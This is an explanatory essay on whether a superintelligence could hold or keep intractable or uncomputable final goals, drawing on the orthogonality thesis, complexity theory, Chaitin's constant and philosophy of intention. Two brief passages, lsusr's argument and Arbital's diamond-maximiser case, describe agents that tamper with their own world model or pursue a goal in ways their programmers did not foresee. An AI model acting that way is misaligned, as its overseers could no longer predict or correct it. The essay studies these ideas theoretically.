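# Arguments that intractable goals cannot be the final goals of a superintelligence

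## Final goals, intelligence and what makes a goal intractable

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else, as a traveller wants a train ticket to reach a destination. A superintelligence is an artificial agent that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over which final goals a superintelligence could have, and the best-known answer is that it could have almost any. Some writers make an exception for goals that are too hard. They think a superintelligence might want paperclips or human happiness, but could not want, or would not go on wanting, something it has no way to evaluate or achieve, such as correctly determining, for every possible computer program, whether that program will ever stop running.

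### The orthogonality thesis and its stated limits

The best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph on which each point is a possible agent, and claims that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. His examples are an agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, one that wants to calculate decimals of pi indefinitely, and one that wants to maximise the number of paperclips in its future lightcone, the region of space and time that its actions can still affect.

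Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A search for good plans can serve any goal, so he expects intelligence and final goals to vary independently. The narrow definition also lets him set aside whether a goal is irrational. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but Bostrom leaves that open, because the man could still be a superb planner and the thesis concerns only planning. The same reasoning applies to intractable goals. If intelligence were defined to include the good sense to pick attainable goals, it would follow that no superintelligence has an unattainable one, but that would not settle what a very powerful planner might do.

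Bostrom allows exceptions to the thesis that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for a very complex goal. To have a goal, an agent may need to connect it to its decision-making, which takes processing power. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also allows that an agent may discard part of its utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes) if storing that part uses more resources than its likely benefit justifies. The thesis concerns logical possibility, and Bostrom does not suggest that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whichever goal they chose.

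Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went further, writing in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. In another of his examples, an agent wants to prove a logical statement constructed so that the agent could not prove it if it became more intelligent. Armstrong excludes all such goals, along with goals so complex that merely storing or consulting them would cripple the agent. His restricted thesis is that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goal "of feasible complexity" that does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

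Armstrong's restriction to goals of "feasible complexity" concerns how hard a goal is to describe and look up, so a goal that is short to describe can still be hopeless to achieve. He notes in a footnote that an intelligent agent could have the goal of disproving a basic rule of classical logic within classical logic. The agent would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, and would start trying to do that.

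Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a later article by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others for a website explaining mathematics and AI safety, states the thesis in terms of tractability: "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." In the article's argument, aliens offer humanity a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would estimate how many paperclips a given policy, or complete plan for what to do in each situation, would yield, and they would search for a policy that yields many. Neither task depends on why anyone wants the paperclips. So if a mind can do both for money, there can be a mind that does both because it wants paperclips for their own sake.

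Yudkowsky and his co-editors distinguish a weak and a strong form of the thesis. On the weak form, some possible agent pursues the goal. On the strong form, that agent also needs no added complication, so it need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to facts about itself. One can test the strong form by comparing a superintelligence paid to make paperclips with one that simply wants them. If the second had to be kept slightly less intelligent so that it didn't notice how pointless paperclips are, the strong form would be false. A defender can't attribute that problem to the difficulty of the goal itself, which covers only the search for effective actions in the world. Any special problem in continuing to want paperclips would therefore be evidence against the thesis.

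The article claims only that at least one suitable design exists, and particular designs may well fail. A theoretical agent called AIXI-tl, for instance, can care only about its own sensory input. The claim excludes goals that dictate the agent's reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. It also excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, which no payment would help anyone achieve. In the comments below the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the claim was made far too confidently even with these exceptions, partly because an agent with a more complex goal might always have to do slightly more work.

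Paperclips are an easy case, and the argument for the weak form relies on this: because the goal is tractable, an agent that pursues it can exist. For an intractable goal, "as tractable as their goals" has two possible readings. It could concede that no such agent is possible, or it could predict an agent that wants the goal and gets exactly as far as a well-paid agent would, which may be nowhere. The second reading fits the article better, since the article compares how well the two agents would do and doesn't say that the agent that wants the goal can't exist when both do badly. But the article never argues for this reading, and one reader complained in the comments that the argument seems to be about the difficulty of accomplishing goals rather than of holding them. The dispute over intractable goals concerns the difference between the two.

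Some criticisms of the thesis do not depend on how difficult a goal is. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects any absolute separation of intelligence from values, because intelligence evolved to serve survival and what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If this is right, it counts against a final goal of making paperclips as much as against an uncomputable one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more cautious version of the thesis, roughly that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal. This version would still hold if intractable final goals were proved impossible, because many other undesirable goals would remain possible.

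### Intractable, uncomputable, independent

A problem is *intractable* if an agent could solve it in principle, but only with more time or memory than any realistic agent has. An example is finding the shortest round trip through a list of delivery addresses. A driver could find it by comparing every possible trip, but 20 addresses allow about 6 × 10^16 different round trips, and each further address multiplies that number. Computer scientists conventionally call a problem feasible if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains. Problems that require exponentially many steps are traditionally considered intractable. Cleverer ways to plan a route handle many real lists quickly, but nobody has found one that avoids exponential growth in the worst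 case, or proved that none exists.

*Uncomputable* is a stronger term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines a computable problem as one that a computing device can solve in principle. For an uncomputable problem, no algorithm gives the right answer on all inputs, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no general procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Logicians call a yes-or-no problem of this kind undecidable. Faster hardware doesn't help, and neither does greater intelligence if the agent is itself running an algorithm.

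A statement is *independent* of a formal system (a set of axioms with rules of inference) when neither the statement nor its negation can be derived within the system. For example, the proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees relies on Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. His other axioms don't settle the sum, because they are compatible with both a flat surface, where it is 180 degrees, and a saddle-shaped one, where it is less. The statement is independent of those axioms but provable once the parallel axiom is added, so independence is always relative to a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* corrects a common misunderstanding on this point. Kurt Gödel showed that, as long as a mechanical procedure can recognise the axioms, any consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic has independent statements, and adding axioms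 never eliminates them all. He did not show that any particular statement is beyond proof by every means.

Logicians coined these terms for problems and statements, so applying them to goals takes some care. "Intractable" and "uncomputable" describe infinite families of questions. A yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable, because either an algorithm that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, even if nobody will ever know which. A goal concerning one particular program is therefore not uncomputable in the strict sense, although an agent with that goal might never find out whether it had succeeded. Likewise, the shortest trip through five addresses is easy to find. A goal takes on the difficulty of a family of questions when success requires the agent to deal with the whole family, or with a member of it that is large or awkward enough.

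### Utility functions and expected utility

Decision theorists usually describe what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they satisfy the goal. An agent seldom knows for sure which outcome its action will bring, so it has to weigh the scores by probabilities. The expected utility of an action or policy *a* is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is given *a*:

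$$EU(a) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid a)\, U(w)$$

Here *w* ranges over the possible outcomes, U(w) is the score of *w*, and P(w | a) is its probability if the agent does *a*. Decision theorists often take this probability to be the agent's credence, or degree of confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered is worth 5 whatever the weather, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry and unburdened is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

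If the scores are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the three outcomes stay in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected score of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. To choose under uncertainty, an agent therefore needs a goal that specifies how much better one outcome is than another, not only how the outcomes rank.

Armstrong regards the orthogonality thesis as trivially true for an agent with a separate utility function written by its programmers, because they can replace that function without changing the planning machinery. He adds that neural networks, evolved programs and human beings have no such component, and he argues for the thesis on other grounds for them.

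### What "evaluating a goal" can mean

The formula defines expected utility but does not show that any agent can compute it. The objection that an agent cannot evaluate its goal could refer to any of four quite different tasks. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can serve as an example.

The agent must represent its goal, which means having the function U in some form. Something in the agent must specify what counts as a paperclip, including whether plastic ones do, and that more paperclips are better. The agent may also want to check an outcome after it has come about by applying U to it. For paperclips, this means going to the warehouse and counting them.

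Predicting means working out what an action would lead to, such as how many paperclips there will be in a year if the agent buys a wire-bending machine. The probabilities P(w | a) describe this, and the people in the alien story asked the same kind of question about a given policy. Finding a good action means searching through everything the agent might do, such as buying that machine or building a steelworks, for something with a high expected count. An agent could be good at predicting the results of any plan it is given and still fail to find a good one because there are so many possible plans. The delivery driver is in much this position. He can state what he wants, measure any route on the map and foresee what driving it would involve, but still not find the shortest route.

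Even a simple goal can be hard to check. Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all meet the specification. Each test is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do it will keep testing, because it never becomes entirely certain. An agent that wants to maximise paperclips across its whole future lightcone can never inspect the finished outcome, because the outcome is not finished while any agent is around to inspect it. If agents could hold only goals whose complete outcome they could check, the paperclip maximiser, which is the standard illustration of the orthogonality thesis, would be ruled out along with the uncomputable cases. Anyone who wants to exclude intractable goals but allow paperclip maximising needs a more careful condition.

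Writers who want to exclude intractable goals make one of two claims. The stronger is that a highly intelligent agent could not have such a goal, because nothing about the agent would amount to its wanting that outcome rather than another. Armstrong's working definition makes this somewhat plausible at first. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and an agent that never gets near its goal will not do this. This implication is in some tension with his footnote about disproving logic. The weaker claim is that an agent might start with such a goal but would drop it once it was intelligent enough to see that it could not evaluate or achieve it. The restricted thesis does not rule this out, because Armstrong frames the thesis as a claim about which agents can exist and declines to argue that goals and intelligence vary freely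 as an agent develops.

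## The case that a goal must be evaluable to be held

The claim that a highly intelligent agent could not have an intractable final goal needs a premise about what having a goal involves. An agent *holds* a goal if the goal determines how outcomes rank for the agent, even if the agent never brings about a highly ranked outcome. To show that no agent can hold an intractable goal, one must identify something an agent has to be able to do with a goal in order to hold it, and then show that no agent can do this with an intractable goal. The agent might have to describe the goal, compute with it, take guidance from it or reveal it in behaviour. Another argument starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world it wants to change.

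### Describing the goal

There is a sound argument that every agent has some goals it cannot hold. To hold a goal, an agent must contain something that specifies which outcomes are better than others. But every agent has limited memory, and some goals have no description short enough to fit in it.

*Cognition and Intractability*, a book by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues about the limits of computation in cognitive science, uses the example of a customer who can choose any combination of 30 pizza toppings, which allows more than a billion different pizzas. If her tastes follow no pattern at all, so that how much she likes ham and pineapple separately doesn't predict how much she likes them together, only a table with an entry for every pizza can record what she wants. A laptop could store that table. With 300 toppings, the table would need about 2 × 10^90 entries. The observable universe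 has only about 10^80 atoms, so no agent in it could hold such tastes as a goal, however intelligent it was.

Armstrong's exclusion of overly complex goals covers such cases. His examples are a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and an agent that needs twenty years each time it looks up its goal.

Less extreme goals can also be too complex for a simple mind. An animal that cannot do mathematics will not value the elegance of a proof, and a species with very simple brains is unlikely to have the values of social animals. But while an agent must understand what its goal is, it need not know how to attain it. People often want things they have no idea how to get, such as a cure for a disease that no doctor understands. This limit on complexity matters least for a superintelligence, which can represent more goals than any simpler mind.

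An agent may not need to store a complex goal in full. In the comments on Arbital's article, Christiano suggested that it could store a pointer to the goal instead, and want whatever is written in a certain envelope, much as an executor can intend to carry out a will she has not yet read. Christiano thought that the pointer might still take up more room than the simplest goals do, which would make the agent slightly less efficient. A pointer also doesn't help if the text in the envelope fills five planets, because the agent then can't find out in any reasonable time what it is supposed to want.

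A short description can also fail if it doesn't refer to anything. In *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment thread on the same article, Geraschenko (2016) asks whether a powerful agent could maximise phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that early chemists believed burning things give off. He also wonders whether a paperclip maximiser might interpret the word "paperclip" more loosely once it learns that static electricity can hold papers together. Yudkowsky replied that he did not think paperclips and phlogiston should get different answers. Still, an agent that learns modern chemistry has to settle what, if anything, now counts as phlogiston. If nothing in the agent settles this, its goal does not rank the outcomes it now knows to be possible, and it no longer has a definite goal.

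The argument from description therefore excludes goals that are too long for an agent to store or consult, and goals too confused to apply to the world as the agent understands it. Most of the goals in dispute have neither problem. The goal of correctly determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop fits into one sentence. So does Arbital's example of an exceptionally intractable goal, which is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digital record of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard procedure that scrambles a file of any size into a number 512 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a file that gives a chosen number, so a large payment would not help anyone achieve this goal, even though it is easy to write down.

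### Computing with the goal

Perhaps a mind holds a goal only if it can work out what the goal implies, in which case having the goal written down is not enough. Van Rooij (2008), in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, discusses the view that human cognitive capacities must be computationally tractable because brains have limited resources. On this view, a theory of how people think is implausible if the process it describes would take millions of years. *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences* applies the same constraint to artificial systems, which also have limited resources. A superintelligence would have far more computing power than a brain, but a problem whose computational demands grow exponentially with its size would soon exhaust that too.

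Cognitive scientists often model a capacity as a function from situations to responses. Many of their models imply that people respond optimally, but computing the optimal response is often intractable. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who defend such models, answered that people only behave *as if* they did the calculation, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider five meanings of "as if" and argue that none of them removes the problem. No known physical process, conscious or not, computes such functions in a realistic time. Evolution cannot have stored the answers in advance, because people cope with an unlimited range of new situations. Approximate answers are often as hard to compute as exact ones.

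Their remaining case, rules of thumb, matters most for goals. A fast rule of thumb must depart from an intractable function on infinitely many inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a mind which uses the rule is simply computing a different function, and that the theory should describe that function instead. One could say the same about goals:

1. A mind can compute only tractable functions.
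2. To hold a goal, a mind must compute the function that the goal defines.
3. An intractable goal defines an intractable function.
4. Therefore no mind can hold an intractable goal.

According to this argument, an agent that appears to have an intractable goal actually has whatever easier goal its rules of thumb serve perfectly.

A goal defines a utility function, which scores outcomes. Together with facts about the environment, the utility function determines a behaviour function, which gives the best response to each situation. Van Rooij and colleagues are concerned with the behaviour function. They follow a procedure devised by the psychologist John Anderson, in which the researcher first specifies the system's goals, then describes its environment and computational limits, and derives the best behaviour from these. If the behaviour function is intractable, they recommend first restricting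 the situations it covers. A theory of bird flight, for example, can cover ordinary weather without covering every possible storm. The restricted function still counts as rational by the original analysis, and the goals do not change.

They send the researcher back to the assumptions about goals, environment and limits only if no restriction works. That last step allows intractability to count against a hypothesis about what someone wants, but it doesn't support the argument, because these researchers are explaining things that people do well, often in a few seconds. A function that nobody could compute must be the wrong explanation for that success, whereas an agent that never attains its goal has no such success to explain.

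The pizza customer shows how much the two functions can differ in difficulty. Suppose her tastes do follow a pattern. She gives each topping a score and adjusts the total for each pair of toppings, because she likes ham with pineapple and dislikes pineapple with olives. For 30 toppings this takes 30 scores and 435 adjustments, and she can rate any pizza by adding up the numbers that apply. But Van Rooij and colleagues note that no method can find the best pizza in a realistic time for long lists of toppings, unless a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists accept is false. Checking every combination at 100 a second would take about four months for 30 toppings and about 350 years for 40.

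So she orders a good pizza. If the waiter then offers her one that she rates higher, she will swap. Her rule of thumb explains what she ordered, and her ranking explains the swap. If she wanted only what her rule of thumb produced, she would keep the first pizza. In this case the tractable cognition thesis limits the procedure she can run but not her ranking.

The case is harder when nobody can compute even the score. If an outcome's score depends on whether a certain program ever stops, an agent may observe the outcome and still not know how good it is. The second premise would then exclude the goal, so it matters whether the premise is true. Consider an art collector who wants genuine Vermeers. She may own a forgery that no test will ever expose, so she has no procedure that sorts every painting correctly, but she still wants genuine ones. She pays for pigment analysis, values a painting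 less when doubts arise, and would not be satisfied if someone offered to hide the evidence from her. She ranks paintings by who painted them, and she estimates who that was. An agent could likewise estimate whether a program stops, provided it can have sensible credences about mathematical questions that it cannot answer. The thesis does rule out a mind with an internal routine that returns the correct score for every outcome, but the collector wants genuine Vermeers without having such a routine for paintings.

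### Taking guidance from the goal

Estimates may be of little use if the agent has almost nothing to base them on. The philosopher James Lenman raised this worry about consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) explains that his argument starts from the observation that many actions affect which people will exist. If a visitor delays a couple by an hour one evening, they may conceive a different child, whose descendants will do different things for as long as the family lasts. The foreseeable consequences are tiny compared with the rest. Lenman infers that people have no idea which actions consequentialism recommends. He argues that consequentialism is therefore inadequate, because an adequate ethical theory must guide action.

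He was arguing against a moral theory, but a similar argument can be made about final goals. A final goal has to guide the agent that holds it. An agent gets no guidance from a standard it cannot apply, and no agent can apply the standard an intractable goal sets. So an intractable goal cannot be any agent's final goal.

The argument is weaker when applied to whether an agent can have a goal, because Lenman's requirement is a condition for a good ethical theory, and people can believe a bad one. If he is right, consequentialists have adopted a theory that fails at its purpose, but they have still adopted it, and many give money or change careers because of it. Getting from "this goal would guide an agent badly" to "no agent can have this goal" requires the much stronger premise that nothing counts as a goal unless the agent can apply it.

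Consequentialists have a reply that also works against the stronger premise. The philosophers Eugene Bales and Peter Railton distinguished a criterion, which determines whether an action succeeds, from a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses what to do. Suppose a landowner plants an oak wood because she wants people to enjoy it in two hundred years. Her criterion is whether they enjoy it, and she will never be able to apply it. Her procedure is to buy healthy saplings, fence out the deer and leave some money for a forester. She could follow every step without thinking about the distant future. The criterion still explains why she chose this procedure, and why she would change it if she learnt that oaks will not survive a warmer climate.

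*Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, makes the related point that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can reliably track it. The same order holds for goals, because saying that an agent has no idea which actions serve its goal presupposes that it has the goal. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about the external world. Few people conclude from sceptical arguments that there is no external world, and Dorsey thinks cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles those who believe in an external world.

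Other philosophers deny that the ignorance is as complete as Lenman supposes. *Clues for Consequentialists* uses statistical theory to argue that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though nobody can trace the effects of any one act. If so, a standard that an agent cannot apply case by case can still help it choose a strategy. This reply requires a pattern that the agent can detect, and for some intractable goals there may be none. An agent with such a goal might have no reason to prefer one action to another, though its goal could still rank outcomes.

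### Recognising the goal in behaviour

If a goal has no visible effect on what an agent achieves, one may wonder what makes it that agent's goal at all. Computing the first 1,000 digits of Chaitin's constant is a good test case. To define the constant, take a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of a longer one, and generate a program by tossing a coin for each bit. Chaitin's constant, Ω, is the probability that the resulting program eventually stops:

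$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{stops}} 2^{-|p|}$$

Here |p| is the length of program *p* in bits, so each program that stops adds the probability of producing it by coin tosses.

The digits are hard to find because they contain so much information. Suppose someone knew the first *n* binary digits. They could run all programs side by side and add 2^(−|p|) to a total whenever a program *p* stopped. Eventually the total would reach the number given by those *n* digits. Any program of at most *n* bits still running then would never stop, because stopping would add at least 2^(−n) and make the total larger than Ω. A thousand decimal digits carry about as much information as 3,300 binary ones, so they would reveal which programs of up to that length stop. One such program might search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's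 conjecture. Like the answer to a question about a single program, the digits are computable in the strict sense, but that does not help anyone find them.

Suppose one superintelligence, the seeker, wants to know these digits, and another, the censor, wants nobody ever to know them. Nobody ever learns the digits, so on this point the two agents bring about the same result. If an agent's goals must show up in what it brings about, there seems to be no basis for saying that the seeker wants to know the digits rather than to avoid knowing them.

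By Armstrong's working definition, if an agent ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is among its goals. The seeker ends up without the digits whatever its circumstances, so by this test it wants to be without them.

But the two agents share only this one result and can otherwise behave very differently. Running programs and adding up their contributions gives a total that rises towards Ω from below, although nobody can tell how close it is. The seeker would build computers to push the total higher, and the censor would switch them off. Even if neither agent ever had a computer, one could ask what each would do with one. If offered a book that might contain the digits, the seeker would compare them with the best total so far, while the censor would burn the book. If the programming language were replaced by a very simple one whose digits were easy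 to find, the seeker would find them and the censor would try to prevent that. Armstrong's test gives the right answer once the starting positions include hypothetical ones in which the agent could succeed.

Offering to alter the seeker's memory so that it becomes certain some random string is correct would also show whether it wants the digits or only wants to be convinced that it has them. An agent that only wants to be convinced should accept, but one that wants the digits should refuse because the alteration would stop it looking for them.

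The agent's internal structure is another kind of evidence. If its programmers wrote a separate utility function for it, one can read that function and see whether finding more digits raises or lowers an outcome's score. Armstrong calls such a function prescriptive, in contrast to a descriptive one, which an observer constructs to summarise preferences the agent has in some other form. If the agent has only a descriptive utility function, one would have to find whatever state represents the digits and see whether the agent is more or less likely to take an action when it predicts that the action will reveal more of them.

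Some uncertainty about an agent's goals will remain, as it does for ordinary goals. A paperclip maximiser's behaviour, for example, fits more than one combination of beliefs and desires. If an observer who knows only an agent's choices doubles the credence in rain they attribute to the agent, relative to its other credences, and halves the utility of every outcome in which it rains, the new description predicts exactly the same choices. Van Rooij and colleagues similarly argue that several functions fit any limited set of observations of a cognitive capacity, but that this alone does not show that there is no fact about which one is correct.

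The attribution argument does succeed against one kind of case. Suppose an agent's memory contains the words "find the digits of Ω", but nothing in the agent ever reads them and they would not affect its actions under any circumstances. Then the words are not the agent's goal, but the same would be true if they were about paperclips.

### Being part of the world one wants to change

lsusr, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* that Armstrong's exception for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence is much wider than it looks. An agent that wants to change the physical world needs a model of that world. The agent is part of the world, and if it is powerful it is too important a part to leave out, so its model must include the agent itself. lsusr concludes that every powerful agent of this kind falls under the exception.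 An AI that only plays chess does not, because the game it is trying to win does not contain the AI.

lsusr then describes how this would limit the agent's goals. One process inside the agent keeps adjusting the model so that its predictions are accurate. Another searches for actions that lead to outcomes the agent values. If the search process is much the more capable of the two, it may tamper with the model instead of improving the world. If the modelling process is more capable, it may feed the search misleading predictions, so that the agent acts in ways that make its mistaken predictions come true. To stop the tampering, lsusr argues, programmers have to write "don't break the world model" into the agent's values. A powerful agent could then have only goals that include this clause.

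Even if lsusr is right, the argument would exclude few intractable goals, because an agent can want both an intact model and the digits of Ω. Commenters also doubted that the clause has to be a final goal. An agent that wants to do something difficult has reason to want an accurate model of whatever affects its success, so it can protect the model as an instrumental goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser can predict, while its model still works, that breaking the model would lead to fewer paperclips, so it can reject that plan without an extra clause. One commenter who made this argument added that it only works if the agent starts with a model good enough to make the prediction. Others objected that lsusr treats the modelling and search processes as rival agents with their own plans, which a sensible design would avoid.

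One of lsusr's footnotes fits the commenters' reading better. In it, lsusr makes an exception for an agent that is about to die, since the model will be lost anyway. If an intact model were a final goal, the agent's approaching death would be no reason to stop valuing it. It would be a reason if the goal were instrumental, because the agent would soon have no use for the model.

lsusr's argument also suggests a more general worry. In another footnote lsusr points out that a world model cannot, in general, predict its own outputs, and these outputs affect the world. An agent inside the world therefore cannot perfectly evaluate any plan whose results depend on its own future predictions. In the comments lsusr suggests that this may be a form of computational intractability, which Arbital's version of the thesis already allows for. It does not help to single out intractable goals, however. If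 an agent had to make perfect predictions before it could hold a goal, no agent in the physical world could want paperclips.

### Accomplishing and holding

None of this shows that agents with intractable final goals are possible, and neither do the usual arguments for the orthogonality thesis. One of Armstrong's arguments pairs a goal with a reward signal and gives that signal to an idealised reward-maximising agent, but he makes it only for goals that something can measure. In another, he argues that anyone who thinks no efficient agent could have a particular goal must also believe, among other things, that a wealthy and highly motivated human society could not achieve it. Armstrong thinks this runs against everything we know about human nature, and for most goals he is right. But no society could use an algorithm to determine correctly whether each possible program will stop, whatever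 human nature is like.

The list regains some of its force if "achieve" is changed to "try to achieve". For more than two thousand years, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. The impossibility did not stop them from wanting to succeed, but they did not know about it, so their example does not show whether a mind that knew a task was impossible would still want to do it.

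Geraschenko, a reader, complained that the argument about aliens and paperclips concerns accomplishing goals rather than holding them. He was objecting to the orthogonality thesis, but his distinction counts equally against inferring that a superintelligence could not want the digits of Ω because it could never compute them.

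## The case that an intelligent agent would give up a goal it cannot achieve

Before Lindemann proved in 1882 that squaring the circle is impossible, a sensible geometer might have spent years trying to do it. Once she had followed the proof, she would have stopped. People often abandon hopeless projects, and clear-headed people tend to do so sooner, so one might expect a superintelligence to abandon a hopeless goal almost at once. Anyone who expects this has to explain how believing that a goal is unachievable would lead the agent to stop wanting it.

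### Wishing and intending

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes wishing from choosing and holds that only wishing can survive the belief that success is impossible. People can wish for something impossible, such as immortality, but anyone who claimed to choose it would seem silly. They can also wish for things outside their control, such as a particular athlete winning a competition, but they choose only what they think they could bring about by their own efforts.

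Intending to do something involves more than wanting it most, because it includes a commitment to doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a theory on which a man who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already on the way to doing so, even if he has barely begun. If a final goal is a commitment of this kind, believing that it is impossible seems to undermine it. The effect is most direct if, as Marušić and Schwenkler argue in *Intending is Believing*, to intend to do something simply is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On this view, an agent convinced that it will never find the digits of Ω no longer intends to find them, and it needs no further decision to give up the goal.

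Other philosophers think this condition is too strict, because people seem able to intend something without believing they will succeed. In Donald Davidson's best-known counterexample, a man presses hard on a page because he intends to make ten legible carbon copies, although he has no confidence that he is succeeding. *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, a set of notes on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intention, gives a similar example from Bratman. Someone intends to stop at a shop on the way home but knows he is absent-minded, so he believes neither that he will stop nor that he won't.

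Neither example shows that an agent can intend something it is *certain* it will not do. Bratman's principles are standards of rationality, so an agent whose intentions contradict its own beliefs is open to criticism, but such intentions are still possible. Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction and planning leaves only a little room for an agent that is intelligent but irrational in this way, since an agent that keeps making plans it knows will fail is not very good at planning.

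Even if no superintelligence would intend what it believes to be impossible, it could keep an impossible final goal if final goals are more like wishes than intentions. Aristotle's account favours this view. He says that wish is more for the goal, whereas choice is of what leads to it. For example, people wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make them healthy. An agent that learns there is no way to find the digits of Ω can no longer choose steps towards finding them. But it can still prefer knowing the digits to not knowing them, and it has the goal because it has this preference.

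The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a man who intends to walk home by the shortest possible route but has already taken a wrong turn, so he is trying to do something he can no longer do. When he notices his mistake, he will give up that intention and take the shortest route from where he is, presumably because the original route was only a means of getting home quickly. People abandon many impossible projects in this way, for the sake of some further goal. A final goal has no further goal behind it, so these cases are weak evidence about whether an agent would abandon one.

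We can use the word "goal" only for what an agent actively pursues. The athlete's supporter wants her to win but is not pursuing her victory, so it would not count as the supporter's goal. In this sense, a superintelligence would give up goals it believed to be impossible, but it could still keep the wish and act on it if its beliefs changed. For example, a woman who wishes for immortality and thinks it impossible does nothing about it until she sees convincing evidence that a new drug stops ageing. She would not respond to that evidence if she had also lost the wish.

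Programmers could also build an agent that deletes any goal it judges impossible. That agent would give up its goal because they gave it that rule, and an equally intelligent agent could lack the rule.

### Discovering that the goal has no object

An agent may discover that it was mistaken about the thing it wanted. Yudkowsky told Geraschenko that phlogiston was no different from paperclips in this respect, referring to an argument about an AI that can only conceive of a world made of atoms.

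Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* sets out this argument with a hypothetical case in which programmers in 1900 want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. They know of nothing smaller than atoms, so they let the AI consider only hypotheses in which atoms are the basic constituents of the world. Its utility function counts carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The AI then observes the results of quantum experiments, which no simple world of atoms would produce. The simplest explanation it can still consider is that a gigantic computer made of ordinary atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the AI's camera. The AI therefore tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody knows what it would do as a result.

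The AI behaves exactly like an agent that can conceive of quarks but cares only about carbon that is not made of anything smaller. Let *p* be this second agent's credence that such fundamental carbon exists, let D(a) be the amount of diamond it then expects from action *a*, and let *c* be the constant utility it assigns to every outcome in a world without fundamental carbon. If its actions cannot affect which kind of world it is in, then

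$$EU(a) = p\,D(a) + (1-p)\,c$$

The second term is the same for every action, so the agent chooses whichever action makes D(a) largest. This is true for any *p* above zero, whether it is 0.9 or one in a billion. The discovery of quarks makes *p* very small, but the agent still wants fundamental carbon and acts on the remote possibility that it exists.

A phlogiston maximiser with an equally rigid definition of phlogiston would do the same. It might look for evidence that modern chemists are mistaken, or try to influence a world outside its own where burning things give off phlogiston. The agent could still understand chemistry well and be very good at planning, even though its behaviour would look mad to a chemist.

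The outcome is less predictable if the agent has no fixed definition of what it wants. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. This confuses them, because the thought of moving particles doesn't feel warm. They could decide that real warmth doesn't exist and stop valuing it, or decide that the motion is warmth and value that. Either choice is consistent, because once they had made it they wouldn't want to reverse it, so consistency alone doesn't determine which they should choose. The article recommends that people by default transfer the value to whatever the thing turns out to consist of, but it doesn't claim that every mind must do so.

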